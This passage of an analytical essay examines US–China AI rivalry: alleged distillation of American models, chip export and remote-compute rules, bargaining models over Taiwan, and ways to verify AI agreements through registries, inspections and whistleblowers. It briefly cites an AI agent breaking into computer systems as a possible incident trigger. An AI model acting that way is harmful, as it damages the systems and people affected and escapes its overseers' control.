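The companies allegedly use resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, automated systems switch to another. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

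China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

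The American and Chinese governments both accept that distillation can be legitimate. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The dispute is mainly about access without permission. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the Chinese ministry argues some American companies' regional restrictions are unfair.

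One detail of the advisory looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. This may be a mistake about dates, and it doesn't show the accusation is false. But outsiders can't check the rest without the American companies' account records, and even an accurate count of tokens wouldn't show how much a Chinese model learned from those tokens.

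### What help does to a coming power shift

In the earlier ten-year example, each side would lose 10 by fighting. A attacks before B gains its AI lead because war now is worth 490 to A and peace is worth at most 200. The figure of 200 assumes A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1. If the later chance is q, peace is worth at most 110 + 900q to A.

If chips or models from outside kept q at 0.45, the most A could get from peace would rise to 515, so A would wait. If B then got help that cut q to 0.3, that maximum would fall to 380 and A would attack.

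Too much help for A is also dangerous. If it raised A's later chance to 0.7, B would face decline instead, and B would attack. Both sides wait only if A's later chance is between 0.42 and 0.58.

| Loss to each side from fighting | Values of A's later chance at which both sides wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 100 | 0.22–0.78 |
| 155 | 0.10–0.90 |

Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, chip exports are more likely to affect the temptation to sabotage than to cause an open war.

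Distillation is less likely than chips to push A too far ahead, because it mostly copies what B's models can already do. It also depends on B making its models available. A laboratory can protect its best model by keeping it private, but then the model earns no money from customers.

Secret help can postpone a war without preventing it. Suppose smuggled chips keep q at 0.45, so A has no reason to attack this year, but B still thinks q is 0.1. Next year B offers A 80 of the remaining 900, which is what A could expect from war if q were 0.1. A refuses because it expects 0.45 × 900 − 10 = 395 from war. A could avoid this war by revealing the chips, but B might then seize them or close the smuggling route. Spaniel and Savun found that military aid can likewise remove the reason for an early attack and still leave a risk that bargaining fails later.

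Distillation creates a similar problem for the estimates that put Chinese models three to eight months behind. A test score measures what a model can do, but not how far its developer would fall behind without American models to copy. If American companies secretly alter their models' answers, the Chinese laboratories may not know how much they have gained from copying either.

A supplier that can cut off help has leverage only if the recipient can keep the help by behaving well. If A knows that its chip supply will stop next year whatever it does, and that q will then fall from 0.45 to 0.3, it has a reason to attack now. If A would lose the supply only by attacking, it has another reason not to attack.

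### Chip sales to China in late 2026

In January 2026 the US government began to consider requests to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar older chips to China case by case, after refusing almost all of them. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. By 11 May, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, the government had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested.

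In July, a senior US export official told Congress that only a very small number of the approved Nvidia H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing let in some H200s in August but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

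On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter.

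An H200 has the same maximum computing power as an H100 by the measure used in US export rules, so a company with 10,000 H200s has as much computing power as the secret site considered earlier, which could train DeepSeek-V3.2 in 12 days. The 600,000 in Hong Kong have more than half the computing power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

Even openly licensed chips are hard to count. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong figure, each chip would have cost $4,000, a fraction of the usual price. So either Nvidia didn't count most of them as sold in that quarter, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

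### Renting compute in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China.

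On 19 November 2026 a new US rule restricted this trade. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls through third countries. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

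Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, which applies if the exporter reports the sale. This makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to build in those countries.

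The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the same assumptions as before, 750 H100s would take about 160 days to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and seven years to train GPT-5. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected ones. Those chips could be useful for experiments or serving customers, but they would be hard to combine for one large training run.

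The rule may face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a new law to change this. Data centres may also not know who ultimately owns their customers. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

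### For and against export controls

Supporters of export controls want to slow China's progress and preserve an American lead. In the ten-year example, this makes sense if outside help is about to push the laggard past the leader. It could also make the race safer if a clear leader takes more care, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities. Just Security adds that capabilities extracted from American models may reach China's armed forces and intelligence services.

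But if China expects to fall behind, export controls enlarge the power shift it fears and give it more reason to sabotage the leader. They may also replace legal sales with smuggling and rented compute, which a government can't count the same way. And they encourage China to make its own chips, which would leave Washington with less to withhold in a later crisis. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

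Selling chips doesn't necessarily create dependence either, because the buyer may refuse them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its reliance on American technology. So in late 2026 Beijing was keeping out many chips that Washington had approved. The new rule on rented compute is likely to matter more, since Chinese companies were using those data centres.

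Controls on chips are also less effective if laboratories can copy the models that run on them. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society says Washington may have to treat the outputs of AI models as a form of technology transfer (quoted in The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*). But restricting access to the models would affect ordinary customers too.

### Taiwan as supplier and stake

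Taiwan affects both sides' chip supplies because Taiwan's TSMC makes H200s and many other advanced chips. Feng (2025), in *How does uncertainty over a critical asset*, a bachelor's thesis at Emory University, models what happens when such an asset is at stake. China proposes a settlement, Taiwan accepts or fights, and if Taiwan fights, the United States decides whether to join. Settlements run from 0, China's ideal, to 1, Taiwan's ideal, and each side's loss is the square of the settlement's distance from its ideal.

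The settlement also affects the future balance of power, with a weight V that represents how much the chips will matter. Taiwan wins with probability p alone and p′ with American help. A share r of the chips' future value survives a war between China and Taiwan, and a smaller share r′ survives if the United States joins. If the United States wants the same settlement as Taiwan, it intervenes when this would cost it no more than

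(p′ − p) + (r′p′ − rp)V.

Suppose American intervention raises Taiwan's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7, and that 80 per cent of the chips' value survives a war without intervention but only 50 per cent survives the larger war with it. The United States will then accept a cost of up to 0.40 if the chips have no value (V = 0) and up to 0.62 if V = 2, so more valuable chips make intervention more likely. If only 30 per cent survived the larger war, the limit would fall from 0.40 at V = 0 to 0.34 at V = 2, and more valuable chips would make intervention less likely.

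Feng finds that the United States can't credibly announce in public how willing it is to fight, because it would gain by bluffing. Under some conditions it can tell Taiwan the truth in private. China then has to guess. It can make a generous offer that Taiwan will accept in any case, or a lower one that Taiwan will refuse if it knows that American help is coming. If war costs China and Taiwan 0.1 each, Feng's formulas give these results:

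| Future importance of the chips (V) | Generous offer | Low offer | China makes the low offer if the chance of US intervention is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 85% |

If the chance of intervention is 30 per cent, there is no war when V is zero, but a 30 per cent chance of one when V is 2. Feng also argues that China would make a deal if the chips were important enough, because it would have too much to lose. In this example, China instead becomes willing to take larger risks as V rises.

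The model also implies, oddly, that more damage to the factories makes China bolder, because damage reduces what China loses if it is defeated but not what it gains if it wins. If 50 per cent of the chips' value survived the larger war, China would make the low offer only when the chance of intervention was below 49 per cent. If 70 per cent survived, that threshold would fall to 34 per cent. A government that wanted working factories would weigh the damage differently.

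In a second version, only Taiwan knows how important the chips will be. It refuses low offers even if the chips won't matter much, hoping to draw in the United States. Washington knows this, so it relies on what it already believed about the chips. This version seems less realistic because American companies design many of the chips and train the leading models, so Washington may understand the chips' importance at least as well as Taiwan does.

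Taiwan's chip factories can also discourage China from attacking if a war would cut off supplies it needs. Feng cites the historian Chris Miller, who notes that the Chinese company Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer by the end of the 2010s. In 2020 US sanctions stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Export controls and Beijing's own limits on imports reduce what China would lose if a war destroyed the factories, though China has other reasons to avoid such a war.

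Capturing Taiwan's factories might not give China the best chips, because making them requires software and machines that the United States and its allies control. But losing the factories would badly damage the American chip supply, which Miller says would take years to replace. If China learned to make enough of its own chips, it could slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's exports, even without getting the factories to work. Building more factories outside Taiwan would weaken China's motive for cutting off exports, but also give the United States less reason to defend the island.

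## Can rivals show each other enough about their AI programmes to reach an agreement?

A government could try to agree limits on AI with a rival, or at least an exchange of warnings, instead of sabotaging the rival's programme, outpacing it or depriving it of resources. Each side would then need to know whether the other was keeping its word. States can use spying to check things that are too big to hide. To check the rest they need inspections, which may reveal more than the inspected state can safely show.

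### Why spying is seldom enough

Suppose American agencies correctly conclude that China is keeping to an agreed limit on AI. That reassures Washington, but Beijing learns nothing from it about whether the United States is complying. If the agencies find a violation instead, Washington may not be able to prove it without exposing a spy or an intercepted message. And a state that is complying now can still start a secret programme later if it expects to get away with it.

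Some arms agreements have relied on spying alone. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the most successful arms agreement between the world wars covered only large warships, which governments could reliably track through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

Iraq's weapons programmes were much harder to follow. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years after the 1991 Gulf War. They became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American agencies expected Iraq to hide its programmes so well that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

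### How open is open enough?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A fears that state B will arm, so it offers B better terms for not arming. B will comply only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. But A will break the agreement if it learns so much about B's defences from inspections that it would rather attack.

The first condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here τ is the chance each year that A detects secret arming, λ is the chance that a year's arming succeeds, and k is what that year costs B. W is what B could secure once armed, V is what it gets if caught, and S is what the two sides save by keeping the agreement. As before, δ is the weight on next year.

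Suppose the dispute is worth 100 over all future years and δ is 0.9. War now would bring A 60 and B 20. Arming in secret reduces B's payoff by 1 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of success each year. If it succeeds, B could secure 70. A does best to attack at once unless the two sides have an agreement. B complies with an agreement if A has at least a 31 per cent chance each year of catching it arming. If A's spies have only a 10 per cent chance, the two sides need inspections to make B comply.

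The second condition limits how much those inspections can reveal. B needs at least 29 from the agreement, because otherwise it would do better to expel the inspectors and start arming. That leaves at most 71 for A. A expects 60 from war, and if inspections raised that above 71, it would attack.

| What A gains in a war from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to stop B cheating | Most detection B can safely allow |
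|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 66% |
| 3 | 43% | 47% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% |

In the last row, no level of openness works, because anything revealing enough to convince A reveals too much for B. Both would still be better off with an agreement than with war.

Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement is always possible in the first row, where inspectors learn nothing of military use, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon. So even a fast and dangerous AI technology wouldn't by itself rule out an agreement. But the faster B could build the weapon, the more inspections that reveal anything of military use would hurt the chances of an agreement. If B's yearly chance of success rose from 20 to 30 per cent, an agreement in the second row would require 91 per cent detection but allow only 41 per cent.

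Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This adds to another explanation, that Saddam didn't want to look weak. Iran has similarly complained that inspections served its attackers. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France would not limit its arms without them. But in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of medium-range missiles, after they came to see the risk from inspections as small.

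The evidence comes from cases that Coe and Vaynman chose, and it depends on what officials believed about the risks. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, so the problem is important, but the figure doesn't show how many agreements the problem prevented. The model also rules out false alarms and assumes that one side learns at once when the other has armed. That last assumption may not hold for AI, because a laboratory could finish a powerful system and tell nobody.

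### When a state will accept a deal, and at what price

In a later theory, *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe ask when a rival can persuade a state to stop seeking nuclear weapons. They argue that deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success. The threat of sanctions can enforce an early deal. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but it must offer the state more. Deals are less likely in between, presumably because the programme is already worth continuing but the rival isn't yet ready to fight over it.

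The prospect of a generous late deal can also prevent an early one. Suppose a state can accept a deal worth 12 now or continue its programme in the hope of a deal worth 30 later. If it thinks it has an even chance of getting the later deal, and nothing otherwise, it expects 15 on average from continuing, so it refuses the 12. A government that hopes to limit AI before anyone is close to a decisive lead may face the same problem, because a rival can expect better terms once its programme looks more threatening.

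Spaniel (2019) explains why such payments can last. The rival keeps paying because the state would otherwise start to build.

Inspections can reduce the detection needed for an agreement by making a secret programme more expensive, as Spaniel argued about Iraq. In the example above, if inspectors at the obvious sites forced B to hide its work somewhere that cost 4 a year instead of 1, the detection needed would fall from 31 per cent to just under 10 per cent, which A's spies could manage alone. For AI, inspectors in the big declared data centres might push a secret project into a small or underwater site with its own power supply. That would make the project a worse investment even if the inspectors never found the site.

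Benson and Wen (2012) compare verifiable programmes with ambiguous ones. In their models, inspections are usually more likely than ambiguity to bring peace and non-proliferation, although leaving a rival in doubt is best for everyone under some limited conditions.

### What inspectors could check in an AI programme

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match. Both countries could continue their AI programmes, and would agree only not to surprise each other.

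| Proposal | What it could prove | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and whether any are missing | A country's total computing power and its suppliers | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| On-chip records | How much computing a chip has done and whether it joined a large run | The timing of a laboratory's experiments | Unproven against a government that has the chips in its hands |
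| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips and their connections match the declaration | Weak points, and military work at the same site | Mostly a matter of agreeing on access |
| Embedded evaluators | What an unreleased model can do | The model's weaknesses and the laboratory's methods | Promised by some American companies, with no shared US–Chinese scheme |
| Whistleblower channels | Whether a secret project exists | Anything the informant knows | Quick to set up, but risky for informants |

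A chip registry would start out incomplete, since even Epoch AI has located only a small share of existing frontier chips. It also wouldn't show what each chip is doing, so it would work best alongside records from the chips. In principle, cryptography could let a chip prove that it stayed within a limit without leaking the training method. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

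Daley uses missile silos and biotechnology to illustrate the range of problems inspectors face, and data centres fall somewhere between the two. A silo is large, fixed and obviously military. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may see valuable trade secrets while finding out which. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking one training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

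Records that look harmless can reveal a lot when a government combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that new technology, including AI and small satellites, can make monitoring easier, but that the extra information may also give one side a military advantage. A country also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from data that its rival stores today.

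Embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside a laboratory, could find what the other methods miss, such as an unreleased model or a better training method that can't be detected from electricity use. But these are also the things a laboratory most wants to hide. China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and the company would not want Chinese evaluators.

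Whistleblowers could reveal a secret site that isn't in any registry. Suppose 200 people work on a hidden project, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance that anyone does falls to 18 per cent. Whistleblowing might therefore reveal more about an open society than about a closed one, and a government that thought so would be reluctant to depend on it.

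*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining several largely independent methods, including features built into chips, devices attached to them and reports from staff. If three methods each caught a secret run 40 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it 78 per cent of the time. But failures can be related, since a site full of unregistered chips could escape both the built-in features and the attached devices.

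### Tip-offs, neutral inspectors and guarantors

Spying becomes more useful once inspectors can act on what it finds. Suppose a secret data centre is in one of 1,000 buildings and inspectors can visit 20 a year. If they choose buildings at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it in a year. If an intelligence agency can narrow the list to 50 buildings, with an 80 per cent chance that the right one is among them, inspectors who visit 20 of those have a 32 per cent chance.

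The agency still has to protect its sources, because a rival that sees inspectors go straight to a hidden door will look for the spy. It could spend half the visits on other buildings as cover, but that would cut the chance of success to about 16 per cent. Inspections also help settle false alarms. If a suspicious warehouse turns out to be mining cryptocurrency, inspecting it does far less harm than sabotaging it would have.

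A neutral body could help by keeping the floor plans and records to itself and sending A only its finding. A would then learn less that was useful in a war. In the earlier table, no agreement is possible when A's gain is 4, but when it is 2, any detection rate from 37 to 66 per cent would allow one. The neutral body would have to resist infiltration, and both sides would have to believe that it could.

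A guarantor could have a similar effect by promising to help B if A attacked while inspectors were in the country. Probably no state could credibly make that promise against either the United States or China. Third countries could more plausibly help as suppliers, by checking chip sales records, admitting inspectors to the data centres they host and refusing to supply a state that cheated. Daley's two-country agreement would need their cooperation anyway, because a developer could otherwise move its training run abroad.

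### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

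In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). That would be useful groundwork for shared standards, but it wouldn't let either country inspect the other's programme. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

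In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

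A channel of this kind requires little openness, since each side reports only its own accidents. It could still prevent one of the mistakes that make sabotage dangerous, because a government whose systems fail could use it to ask whether its rival was responsible. But a saboteur could lie and call an attack an accident, so the victim would also need its own evidence.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained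 how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be about as hard to verify as any on AI, because an outsider can't tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program made the decision, and an inspector would need access to military command systems to find out.

On 20 November Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had planned.

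### Evaluators inside American laboratories

American companies have gone further at home. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

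The White House has since set dates for a broader but voluntary accord with six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

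None of this shows China what American laboratories are doing unless Beijing receives the auditors' findings in a form it can trust. But auditors could create the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs. They would also give the companies practice in letting outsiders see a model without losing control of it, and the same procedures might later work with foreign inspectors. A coordinated slowdown would need similar procedures, because each company would want to know that its competitors had slowed down too.

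### Could any deal be verifiable?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the talks can still help both governments understand the risks. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in arms control generally, both sides have to be open to a deal before verification matters.

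Daley accepts this. His agreement assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, and he says that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage would have no reason to join. Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever makes the next breakthrough gains 10 by hiding it, and the other side loses 20 in an emergency effort to respond. If each is equally likely to be first, agreeing to exchange warnings means each side gives up an average gain of 5 and avoids an average loss of 10. A country with an 80 per cent chance of being first would give up 8 to avoid a loss of 4, so it would refuse. The leader no longer benefits from the exchange once its chance of being first passes two thirds. Whether Washington thinks it is above or below that point may matter more than any advance in chip design.

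Sceptics can also argue that computing power is the wrong thing to measure. If developers learn to train the same model with half the computing each year, after three years a run one eighth the size of the agreed limit could produce a model the limit was meant to catch. Models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing when they answer questions. Daley replies that training is still a useful early sign, because a large run requires chips, power and coordination before there is a finished model. He expects the rules to change with the technology. That seems reasonable for a warning system, but the two governments would have to keep renegotiating while one of them may be pulling ahead.

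Another doubt is political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific result. Opponents of the ban correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but they assumed that the cavity would be easy to dig and hide. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

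Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Governments would then demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying and make the other side offer less. To slow this down, he suggests that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments settle on demands. Scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

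Rivals would have much less time to negotiate and enforce an AI agreement. A secret training run could finish before inspectors found the site, and the developer could then copy the model anywhere. Daley therefore wants chips to send reports during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious runs, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.
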